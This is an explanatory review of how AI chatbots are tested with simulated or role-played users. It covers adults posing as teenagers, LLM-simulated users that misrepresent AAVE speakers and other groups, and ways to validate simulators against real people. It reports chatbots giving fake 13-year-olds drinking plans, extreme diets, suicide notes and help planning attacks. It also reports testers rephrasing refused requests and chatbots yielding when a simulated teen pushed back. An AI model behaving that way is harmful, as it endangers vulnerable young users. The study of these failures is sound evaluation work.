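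The participants were real novices, but they were stand-ins for malicious ones. Most were undergraduates, half studied biology-related sciences, and the researchers paid them by the hour. They had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. But an attacker could study at night, ask other people for help and carry on for longer than eight weeks. Some of these differences favour the participants and others favour attackers, so nobody can say whether the success rates are too high or too low for malicious novices.

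The models are also old, and models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The trial supports a weak claim about how much those models helped those novices. It gives a much better reason to doubt that a model's score on an expert's exam shows how much it would help someone who could not have written the questions.

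### Adults posing as teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United States. They invented a depressed girl called Bridget, a girl called Sophie who was fixated on losing weight, and a boy called Brad who was curious about alcohol and drugs. Each persona had a list of 20 prompts and up to two hours with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time.

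Within two minutes, ChatGPT gave Brad a personalized plan for getting drunk. It gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet within 20 minutes and had written suicide notes for Bridget after 72. These are failures even if no teenager would have phrased the requests as the researchers did. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported that the chatbot typically warned against risky activities before giving detailed plans for them (PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025).

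The prompts' wording matters more for claims about what usually happens to teenagers. One prompt asks how to meet other people with an eating disorder, then adds, "I'm not interested in charities or organised gatherings." A 13-year-old might think that, but the phrasing is oddly formal, and the British spelling doesn't suit an American child. More importantly, the sentence rules out the safest answer ChatGPT could give. Other prompts use slang from online communities devoted to self-harm or drugs, which may be realistic for teenagers who spend time there but probably isn't for others.

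The researchers also knew what they were looking for. When ChatGPT refused, they tried giving an innocent reason for the request, and they accepted its suggested next steps if they thought the result might be harmful. This is a good way to find failures, but a child who wanted help might have stopped at the refusal, changed the subject or followed the chatbot's advice to talk to someone.

### What the 53% counts

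The study's best-known result, that 53% of ChatGPT's responses were harmful, came from prompts sent through OpenAI's developer interface, not from the conversations with Bridget, Sophie and Brad. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. The methodology mentions no step that told the model it was talking to a child, and only one of the prompts gives an age, though several mention parents or school. The group's summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), describes this part as repeating each test 20 times, which readers could take to mean that the simulated teenagers had the conversations again.

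The percentage also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Twenty-four of the 60 never drew a harmful response in 20 attempts. The other 36 drew one in 638 of 720 attempts, or 89%. ChatGPT was therefore fairly consistent about which prompts it answered harmfully, and the 53% mostly reflects how many prompts of each kind the researchers wrote. If they had added another 60 that never drew a harmful response, the figure would have fallen to 27% with no change in ChatGPT. Sending each prompt 20 times gives a good estimate for that prompt, but 60 prompts sent 20 times each are less informative than 1,200 different prompts.

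The researchers did not sample teenagers' conversations, so the 53% doesn't measure what share of those conversations go badly. The developers' interface also didn't reproduce the app's results. ChatGPT gave harmful responses to 45 of the 60 prompts in the app conversations with the three personas, but to 36 through the interface, even though the researchers sent each prompt 20 times there. The group suggests that the app may have additional settings or instructions. The results may also differ because researchers using the app could rephrase requests and build on earlier messages.

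Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, because any unrealistic wording by the adult testers applies to every chatbot tested. In March 2026 the same group and CNN published tests of ten chatbots, using accounts for two supposed 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every interaction.

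### Meta's contractors

Companies also pay adults to play children. In June 2026 WIRED reported that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had created fake under-18 accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, they sent more than 45,000 prompts in a single round that ended in August 2025 and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. Many of the prompts were written as if by a child in crisis.

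The contractors' prompts were meant to draw out answers the chatbots should refuse to give. Of the 3,748 prompts in a spreadsheet WIRED examined, hundreds dealt with suicide and self-harm and at least 239 with sex or romance. Those proportions reflect what Meta wanted to test rather than what teenagers ask about. A failure rate calculated from such prompts would have the same problem as the 53%, even with many more prompts. The Next Web reports no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how the chatbots did.

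Meta called the work a responsible, industry-standard way of making chatbots safe for young people. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, disagreed that a long project with fake children's accounts was standard, and said safety could become a cover for anticompetitive practices. The three companies did not know about the tests, and their terms of service prohibit such tests. The secrecy helped the results in one way, because the companies could not prepare their chatbots for Meta's prompts.

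### How well do adults imitate teenagers?

Adults can easily pass as teenagers in a chat. In *If I tell you I'm 13 online, will you believe me?*, between 83% and 88% of people in chat rooms believed the age the researchers' confederates gave. This result gives the portrayals face validity, but it doesn't show that a real 13-year-old would have said the same things.

Studies of online grooming provide a more direct comparison, because adult volunteers have posed as children to catch offenders. Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets* compared these decoys' messages with Instagram messages donated by real teenagers and found that the language differed greatly. The decoys wrote much like the offenders they were talking to. Ringenberg, in *The DVL in the Details*, notes that researchers have come to doubt that conversations with decoys are representative, partly because decoys and police may not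 make the first contact. Talking to an offender is very different from talking to a chatbot, but in both cases an adult posing as a child has a reason to steer the conversation that a real child does not.

Language models can now play the teenager instead. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios. The researchers produced 983 versions of these scenarios and 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Versions of a scenario share the same conversation up to a certain point, then differ in how the simulated teenager replies. For example, the teenager accepts help in one version and declines it in another, so the researchers can see what difference that reply makes.

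When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, the chatbots failed to keep limits on substance misuse, mental health diagnosis and medication about 10 to 12 percentage points more often. The chatbots' recorded reasoning suggests why. When a chatbot noticed a risk but skipped a step the test required, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. How often a real teenager would get an unsafe answer therefore depends on how often, and how forcefully, teenagers refuse help.

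Mock and colleagues report headline failure rates of 43.3% without special instructions and 24.9% when a system prompt told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and asked it to take extra care. They count a chatbot as failing a safety criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario, so 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. In the comparison of teenagers who accepted or declined help, the failure rates without the system prompt were 19.9% for those who accepted and 23.7% for those who declined.

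Clinicians compared two candidate simulators and rated the chosen one "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. They treat adolescents, so they are better placed than most adults to judge, but Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents checked the replies.

These criticisms have a strong answer, which is that testing real minors would be unethical. Researchers would have to encourage 13-year-olds to ask a chatbot about suicide or drugs, then wait to see whether it gave them dangerous advice. That justifies using adult testers, but it doesn't show that they imitate teenagers accurately. Teenagers can also help without taking that risk, by saying whether the wording of a prompt sounds like them or by donating conversations they have already had, as the teenagers in the Instagram study did.

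## Which people do simulated users represent worst?

In the most direct comparison so far, simulated users were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect many Black Americans speak, and for young adults in India. Surveys also suggest that models make the members of a group too alike and the groups too different from one another. Simulations of young children, people in acute crisis and people who mix languages may be even less accurate, but researchers have rarely checked them against real people.

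### One agent, nine groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer, then picked three tasks at each level of difficulty, from those the agent failed every time to those it completed every time. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each did four of these tasks with the same agent. The researchers removed the customers' names and personalities from the instructions so that participants would write as themselves.

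They recruited about 40 people for each group, but found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. The other US participants were White speakers of Standard American English (SAE).

| Group | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
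| AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The calibration error, the average gap between success rates with simulated and real users, was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

The agent therefore served AAVE speakers worse, and the simulated user also predicted their outcomes less accurately. These are separate problems. If simulated AAVE speakers failed as often as real ones, the calibration error would be zero, and the test would correctly show that the agent served them badly. Conversely, the agent did almost as well with Indian participants as with SAE speakers of the same age, but the simulation was as inaccurate for the Indian participants as for young AAVE speakers.

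The agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. A developer who compared that rate only with the rate for speakers of Standard American English would have found a nearly perfect match, and would have overestimated the agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by 11 percentage points.

The gap in success between SAE and AAVE speakers widened with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 12 in the middle group and 19 among the oldest. After the researchers accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty, SAE speakers' odds of success were about 1.8 times AAVE speakers' overall and 3.5 times among those 55 or over, though the last figure is imprecise because the group was so small. The gap in calibration error rose from 6 points in the youngest group to 10 in the middle one,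 then fell to 6 in the oldest. The evidence that the agent serves older AAVE speakers worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that the simulation represents them worse.

Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. In every country, though, the simulation made the easy tasks look easier than they were for real people.

Part of each calibration error comes from the study's design, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the same simulated results that they later compared with people's. A task with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks that simulated users failed all five times were probably still possible for them. US participants succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks with five simulated failures, but even a perfect simulation would have shown some gap there. This affects every group in the same way,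 so the comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the size of any one error.

The study also doesn't show why the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. The two groups of Americans wrote very similarly on the measures the researchers used. SAE speakers averaged 12.6 words per message and AAVE speakers 12.4, and both used polite expressions in about 19% of messages. Yet the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for SAE speakers. Since all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the SAE speakers White, something other than dialect could also explain the difference.

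As noted earlier, replacing one Claude Sonnet model with another as the simulated customer changed the agent's success rate by 9 points. That is almost as large as the gap between these groups, so an evaluator who finds a gap of that size between simulated and real users can't assume that another simulator would produce the same gap.

### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Simulated groups show two well-documented errors that seem to contradict each other. One is flattening, where the members of a group all give much the same answer. The other is exaggeration, where a person's group predicts their answers far better than it does among real people.

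In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied flattening by comparing 3,200 people with four models from 2023. They asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, and collected 100 answers from each of 16 groups and from models told to speak as members of those groups. The models' answers were less varied than the people's for nearly every group on nearly every measure. For example, models playing non-binary people often said it was difficult to have their pronouns ignored, while non-binary participants pointed out that they don't all use the same pronouns.

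The researchers also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. On the question about life in America, the models' answers were often closer to these imitations than to what members of the group wrote. This happened in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 23 of 24 for White people, so models can misrepresent majority groups too.

Flattening also appears in multiple-choice surveys. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) divided Americans into many small demographic groups and compared their real views on abortion with simulated ones. In 40% of the real groups, more than 95% of people gave the same answer. When GPT-4 and the largest Llama model simulated the groups, 80% were that uniform.

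Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured exaggeration. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to two surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries, and asked for each person's answers. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers was due to group membership:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

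Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in how much Americans trust banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulations. That is an extreme case. For a typical question, models asked for a single answer overstated the share of variation explained by 3 to 14 percentage points. The effect on decisions can still be large. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the most and least favorable groups was more than twice the real one. When asked whether people or the government should be responsible for providing for everyone, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74.

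This finding is compatible with flattening, although Chen and colleagues present the two as opposites. Wang and colleagues measured variety within groups, and η² also depends on variation within groups. Suppose two groups of equal size average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. Group membership then explains 20% of the variation. If a simulation gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.5, group membership explains 80%, even though the gap between the averages hasn't changed.

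The same tendency could also widen the gaps between groups. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. A model that gives every member the group's most common answer will report 100% and 0%. If the real figures were 70% and 55%, it would report 100% for both, hiding the difference. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that models give each profile a stereotyped typical answer. But this can't account for all of the exaggeration, because most of it remained when they asked for the probability of each answer instead.

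How an evaluator prompts the model also affects how much disagreement appears within a simulated group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that simulating people one at a time often produced almost no disagreement, while asking a model to estimate the spread of a whole group's answers made groups look more divided than they were.

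These studies used surveys, so they show less about how simulated people behave in conversation. But a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot treats liberals and conservatives differently would probably start with similar personas. The test might then measure how the chatbot treats exaggerated liberals and conservatives whom few real users resemble.

### Readers of hospital discharge notes

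*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated patients could predict what confuses people about the instructions they take home from the hospital. Ninety-nine adults each read three of four anonymized discharge summaries and answered ten questions about each. Eight were about information, such as whether they knew their diagnosis, and two were about how clear or difficult the summary seemed. Four models answered the same questions while playing patients of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and education levels.

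All four models were overconfident about finding information, choosing "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. On three of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could identify facts such as the diagnosis and the medications, while most people answered that the summary did not provide them. A hospital that relied on these simulated patients could send out instructions in which many readers would not find what they needed.

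Ma and colleagues suggest that the model understands text better than the people it simulates, and can infer facts that they miss. They also suspect that having to reply with a single letter kept the model from expressing doubt, but this explanation is less convincing because "I don't know" was one of the choices.

Sonnet made the opposite mistake when rating how clear the summaries were. People without a college degree most often called three of the four summaries "very clear", but Sonnet, when playing such people, usually chose a less favorable answer. Its most common answers were on average 1.63 steps from theirs on a five-step scale, compared with 0.75 steps for graduates. Two random halves of the less educated participants differed by only 0.38 steps. Sonnet evidently portrayed people with less education as confused, which looks like the kind of stereotype that Chen and colleagues found.

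The study is weaker evidence that simulation fails most for people who have trouble reading. It measured education rather than literacy, and anyone who can't read well would have struggled to complete the survey. Also, only Sonnet showed a large gap between graduates and others. On the questions about information, all four models' most common answers were closer to those of graduates, but only by 0.03 to 0.19 of a step. Across the full range of answers, two of the four models matched the less educated group slightly better.

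### Where the errors come from

One likely cause is who writes the text that models learn from. Wang and colleagues point out that online text rarely identifies its author's race, sex or disability. When a text mentions a group, its author may well be an outsider. A blind person writing about immigration has little reason to mention blindness, but when GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, it said that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers got answers closer to those of Black participants when they gave the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man". This supports their explanation, because names accompany people's own writing more often than labels do.

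*Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language, which includes AAVE, is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open collections of training text. Filtering with one well-known list of blocked words removes a disproportionate amount of this language. This may be why simulated users predict AAVE speakers' results so poorly, but no one has traced the error to the training text.

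Simulated users can also misrepresent people with a large presence online. *PrivacySIM* (2026) had models predict people's privacy choices from descriptions of their attitudes and experience. The predictions were least accurate for people who used AI the most, possibly because the models expected them to share more than they did.

Training a model to be an assistant appears to make it worse at representing the variety in people's answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested one model at successive stages of its training on survey questions from 12 countries. Before assistant training, the model's answers were spread 1.22 times as widely as real people's. After the first stage of assistant training, which used examples of good responses to instructions, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

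Assistant training reduced the spread of simulated answers more for the seven non-Western countries than for the five Western ones. The ratio of simulated to real spread was about the same for both groups before the training, but afterward it was 0.43 for the non-Western countries and 0.81 for the Western ones. Further training on survey answers made the model more accurate but left the simulated Nigerians with only 11% of the real spread. The gap is not inevitable, since the two groups differed very little in one family of models.

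The survey asked whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife. GPT-4o and the model trained on survey answers predicted "never" for every respondent in every country. Real respondents in Kenya averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always. An evaluator testing how a chatbot responds to users who condone domestic violence would be unlikely to find one in this simulated population.

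Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the basic objective of predicting the most likely text. Ziaei's results also complicate that explanation, because the version of the model trained only on that objective showed more variety than real people. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested had been further trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so their experiment could not separate the effect of that training from the effect of the basic objective.

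Assistant training probably also explains why simulated users are so polite. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, polite expressions appeared in 39% of simulated users' messages, about twice as often as in real people's. This excess politeness seems to account for some of the calibration error. When the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers.

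The remaining cause is the persona. Evaluators often try to represent a group by adding a label to a general-purpose simulated user, much as engineers made a female crash test dummy by scaling down a male one. Seshadri and colleagues tried this by giving the simulated user a typical first name and a home city. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. The researchers saw no obvious differences in how the three simulated nationalities wrote.

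Descriptions of personality can have just as little effect on writing. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) described eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. When the instructions listed each customer's traits, motives and typical phrases, a program that compares writing styles could hardly tell the eight apart. It did better when the instructions specified how often each customer should hedge, ask questions or use filler words, although this made little difference with Google's Gemini models. The researchers did not compare the personas with real customers, and they caution that following a style closely does not make a persona sound natural. Together with the surveys, this pilot suggests that a label can change a simulated person's opinions too much without changing their writing enough.

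Demographic labels also contain little information about individuals. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The best model only tied with the table on the American survey, and every model was at least 11 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international one. More capable models did not reliably do better, and Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku.

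### People missing from the reference samples

Researchers can measure these errors only for groups that take part in their studies, so developers cannot tell how badly a simulation represents the groups that are missing. Everyone in the study by Seshadri and colleagues was an adult who said they were at least proficient in English. Only one of the 99 people who read discharge summaries was 65 or older, although older people are especially likely to receive them.

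**Young children** are almost entirely absent. Wang and colleagues included Generation Z, whose youngest members were about 10 at the time, but the age rules for their human studies excluded everyone under 18. Tests of how chatbots treat minors mostly use adults or language models as stand-ins. The evidence on how well models imitate young children is only indirect. Huang cites a paper on limiting what simulated users know, titled in part "'Act Like a 5th Grader' Is Not Enough", which suggests that telling a model to act like a child does not make it forget what an adult knows. A young child may also misunderstand a question or be unable to type an answer, and none of the comparisons covered here measured either problem.

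There is strong evidence that **people in acute crisis** are missing, but the size of the resulting error is unknown. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that healthy people answering questions online do not experience the stress, mental load or symptoms of someone who has just left intensive care. Chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them help fill the gap, but they include only those who were later able and willing to share their conversations. Nobody has compared a simulated user in crisis with a representative sample of people in crisis.

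**People who use several languages** are the only one of these three groups that has been compared directly with simulated users. *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025) studied Korean speakers practicing English with an AI partner. Real learners switched languages in 7.2% of their turns, while simulated learners did so in 76.4% with one model and 73.3% with another. Real learners nearly always switched in the middle of a sentence, but about half of one model's switches came elsewhere. When the models were given examples of real switching, their pattern became more realistic, but they still switched far too often.

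This is strong evidence of a large error, but only for one pair of languages and one activity. A learner practicing English may switch languages for different reasons than an immigrant describing chest pain. Data on other multilingual people are scarce. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) observed people in Aruba and Curaçao who speak four languages, including a Creole, as they used a chatbot, and describes itself as the first known study of this kind.

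## How can bias in a simulated human be detected and corrected?

The best way to detect bias in a simulated human is to compare its results with those of real people, and the same comparison can be used to correct the results statistically. Cheaper checks, such as asking judges whether messages look real or switching to another simulator, can expose some faults but can't show that a simulator is accurate. Even a good correction only makes the results match those of the people in the comparison, who are usually paid to play a part.

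### Asking judges whether messages look real

The weakest of the common checks is to ask people how human simulated messages seem. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated messages from 150 conversations for each use case. They agreed only moderately (0.45, where 1 is perfect), so a simulator's score depended partly on who rated it.

Judges also miss differences that are easy to measure. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to tell conversations with human shoppers from simulated ones. It was right 57% of the time, barely better than the score of about 54% it would have got by always answering "human". A simple program that used only words and pairs of words scored 92%, and a model trained on thousands of examples scored 99%.

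Trained detectors also miss some simulators. One trained only on prompted simulators classified 96% of a fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. A simulator may therefore pass a detector only because the detector wasn't trained on simulators of that kind.

Realism scores become less informative once developers train simulators to get high ones. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulators trained to pass for real users. Human and model judges both found the resulting simulator the hardest to tell from real people. The training rewarded this result, which doesn't show whether the simulator gives up or accepts bad advice as often as people do.

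Judges also can't reliably tell what a user felt. The shoppers in *ConvApparel* reported their own satisfaction and frustration for every turn. Other people's ratings of the same conversations hardly correlated with these reports (0.155 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration), and a judge model did about as badly. The judge model and the outside raters agreed with each other much more (0.58 and 0.49). Agreement with human raters, which evaluators often cite as evidence that a judge model works, therefore didn't mean that this model could tell what the shoppers felt.

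### Swapping the simulator

Evaluators can check for bias by repeating a test with several simulators, without recruiting anyone. If the results differ, at least one simulator must be wrong. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, found a 9-point gap between two Claude Sonnet models. Agreement doesn't rule out bias, because the simulators may all be making the same mistake.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real survey results. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Comparing simulators with one another can therefore miss a bias they share. For example, if 50% of people in a country agree with a statement and all six models put the figure between 69% and 71%, the models closely agree even though each is about 20 points too high.

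Disagreement between simulators was a better sign of invalid estimates for differences between countries than for results in a single country. About two-thirds of the error the simulators shared was the same in every country, so that part cancelled out when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 points off. An invalid estimate of a difference showed more disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single-country estimates and 50% by chance.

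Disagreement is useful for deciding where to spend money on human participants first. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of country comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of invalid estimates among those that could be classified fell from 64% to 55%. But only about a quarter of the remaining comparisons were clearly accurate to within 10 points, and about half were too uncertain to classify, so low disagreement doesn't justify skipping the human check.

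### Running people and simulators on the same tasks

Evaluators can estimate the size of a simulator's bias only by having people and simulators do the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did with customer service. The scores are hard to interpret without a ceiling and a floor as baselines.

A simulator can be expected to match people only as closely as one group of people matches another. Meshi and colleagues measured this by comparing two separate sets of 300 human conversations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the number of turns in a conversation, the statistic was 0.03 between the two sets of people, 0.79 between people and a prompted simulator, and 0.62 between people and a fine-tuned one. The simulators' errors are therefore too large to be explained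 by natural variation among people.

Agreement between people is a misleading ceiling for a simulator's accuracy if the two are measured on different questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) reports that human annotators playing users with a given aim gave the same answer as each other 72.2% of the time. A prompted simulator matched the annotators 67.7% of the time and a fine-tuned one 70.7%. The real gap between simulators and people may be larger, because the study scored the simulators only against answers on which annotators agreed. Those questions were presumably easier, so another person might have matched the agreed answers much more than 72.2% of the time.

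A simulator should at least predict better than a trivial rule, such as always guessing the most common answer. In the replication of the Rel-A.I. study, simulated users predicted differences between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumed no differences. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) compares a language model with a simple statistical model trained on human data. The language model's equivalent sample size is the number of human observations the statistical model needs to predict equally well. If 30 people's answers are enough, a developer who can recruit 30 people has little reason to use the simulator for that prediction.

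With both baselines, an evaluator can calculate how far a simulator has come from the floor to the ceiling:

share of the distance = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the survey predictions by Park and colleagues, the interview-based simulations covered (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%, of the distance, while those based only on facts such as age and sex covered 5%.

### Comparing results group by group

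A simulator can match the overall average while being wrong about every group. Seshadri and colleagues found larger errors for some dialects and countries than for others. Evaluators can also group people by what they eventually did, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* does with customers of a Chinese matchmaking service who talked to an AI sales agent.

The study stopped each real conversation at several points and had a simulator write the customer's next message. A judge model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages were only 0.09 points closer to a purchase than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, but 0.40 points closer for those who never did. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?"

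Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the average error from +0.24 to −0.04, but it made the simulator more resistant when playing both buyers and non-buyers. Simulated buyers were now 0.19 steps too reluctant, and simulated non-buyers were still 0.10 steps too keen. The difference between the two errors barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, and an evaluator who checked only the average would have missed this.

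Comparing groups takes many more participants than comparing averages. If 14% of the people in a group of 40 have an unsafe outcome, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, which is enough to hide a serious bias.

### Comparing results with recorded harm

The strongest check is to compare simulated results with what happens to real users after a system's release, because real users have their own goals and face real consequences. Researchers checked crash test dummies in a similar way, using injury records. The matchmaking study comes close to this check, because 793 of its 2,790 conversations ended in a payment that the company could verify. But a company records payments automatically and seldom learns of harm. No published study appears to have checked a simulated safety test against harm recorded after release.

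Even with good records, this check would come too late for the people harmed. It could also make a useful simulated test look wrong, because if the test reveals a danger and the developer fixes it before release, the predicted harm will never appear in the records.

### Putting the simulator in front of a bad assistant

Developers use simulated users to test new models, and these may behave unlike any model in the conversations the simulator learned from. Meshi and colleagues therefore use a method they call counterfactual validation, which tests whether a simulator reacts realistically to an unfamiliar assistant.

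In one study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes with an AI assistant. Without their knowledge, about a fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, dwelt on minor details, offered irrelevant fun facts and used a worse search system. Participants reported frustration more often with the bad assistant (16%) than with the normal one (6%).

The researchers then tested three simulators. One used only a prompt, another also received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. For this test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good assistant.

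In *ConvApparel*, the simulator given examples and the fine-tuned simulator both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations when they dealt with the bad assistant, as people had. Meshi and Goldman's (2026) summary of the paper for Google Research reports that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, even though its instructions allowed it to quit if annoyed. The simulator given examples was closer to people than the prompted one on 10 of 11 measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on 9.

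This is good evidence that a simulator can learn more than a writing style from human data. But the fine-tuned simulator's distribution of conversation lengths was still far from the human one (Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.44). A version also trained on conversations with the bad assistant did worse (0.67). The more relevant data should have helped, so small differences between these simulators may not mean much.

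The method has so far covered only one kind of bad assistant. A simulator that reacts realistically to a useless shop assistant might still react unrealistically to a chatbot that flatters or manipulates it. A safety evaluator could test this by fitting a simulator to people's conversations with a current chatbot, then checking whether it reacts to an older, more flattering chatbot the way that chatbot's users did.

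### When the simulated person changes with the test

Evaluators often give the same simulated users to two versions of a chatbot and compare the outcomes. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that the two versions may end up with different users, which they call user drift. When this happens, the comparison is not the controlled experiment it appears to be.

A persona might specify only that the user is a 30-year-old man, so the model must infer the rest from the conversation. It may write as a serious athlete when a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and as a man who rarely exercises when another coach speaks more generally. If the second man reports more satisfaction, the second coach may be better, or the second man may just be easier to please.

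In a real randomized experiment, talking to a coach can't change who the participant was beforehand. Let L be the traits in the persona, x the traits it leaves out, a the version of the chatbot and Y the outcome. The average outcomes are then:

real experiment: Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | L)

simulation: Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L)

The formulas differ only in the last term, where the second includes *a*. In the simulation, the mix of unstated traits can depend on the chatbot, so the comparison combines the chatbot's effect with the effect of changing the user. Running more simulations doesn't remove this bias.

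To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about things the chatbot couldn't have changed, such as their race, citizenship or whether they had already heard of the book under discussion. Statisticians call these negative control outcomes. The researchers ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't influence the main result, then calculate the distance between the answers under the two conditions:

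distance = ½ · Σ | P(answer | version 1) − P(answer | version 2) |

For example, if 30% of simulated users say they are conservative after talking to one version and 45% do after talking to the other, the distance is 0.15. Chance alone would produce a distance somewhat above zero, so an evaluator should also compare two runs with the same version.

Lin and colleagues tested models from several families in opinion surveys that began with a leading statement, and in conversations where an assistant praised or criticized a book or film. They found substantial drift overall, but the amount varied greatly. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted, perhaps because they were worse at guessing a user's unstated traits.

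Their remedy is to fill in the missing traits before the comparison. They ask simulated users in both conditions about a trait, pick one of the answers at random and add it to the persona used in both conditions. Adding general facts such as region, income and education increased drift for several models in the survey. Adding answers to questions about the topic itself usually reduced drift, though one model's drift changed little in the conversations.

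As the researchers added traits, the estimated effects changed, then leveled off. This suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, but the study didn't compare the final estimates with human results, so they could still be wrong. The diagnosis also depends on choosing good questions. If a chatbot's tone changes how lonely the simulated user is, asking about citizenship probably won't reveal the change.

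### Why spot checks do not justify replacing people

Researchers who find that a simulator matches people in one setting often use it alone in a related one. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it can't support a confirmatory result, however good the match. They draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions for replacing people's answers with a model's.

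The first condition is that the model has not seen the test cases in training. Otherwise it may do well on published experiments by remembering them, which is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Developers of the largest models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't check this.

The second condition is that the simulator's errors must not distort the quantity the study is estimating. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose chatbot A harms 10% of users and chatbot B harms 20%, and a simulator predicts the right outcome for 90% of users of each. If all its errors with A are false alarms and all its errors with B are missed harms, its estimates will be 20% for A and 10% for B, which ranks the chatbots in the wrong order.

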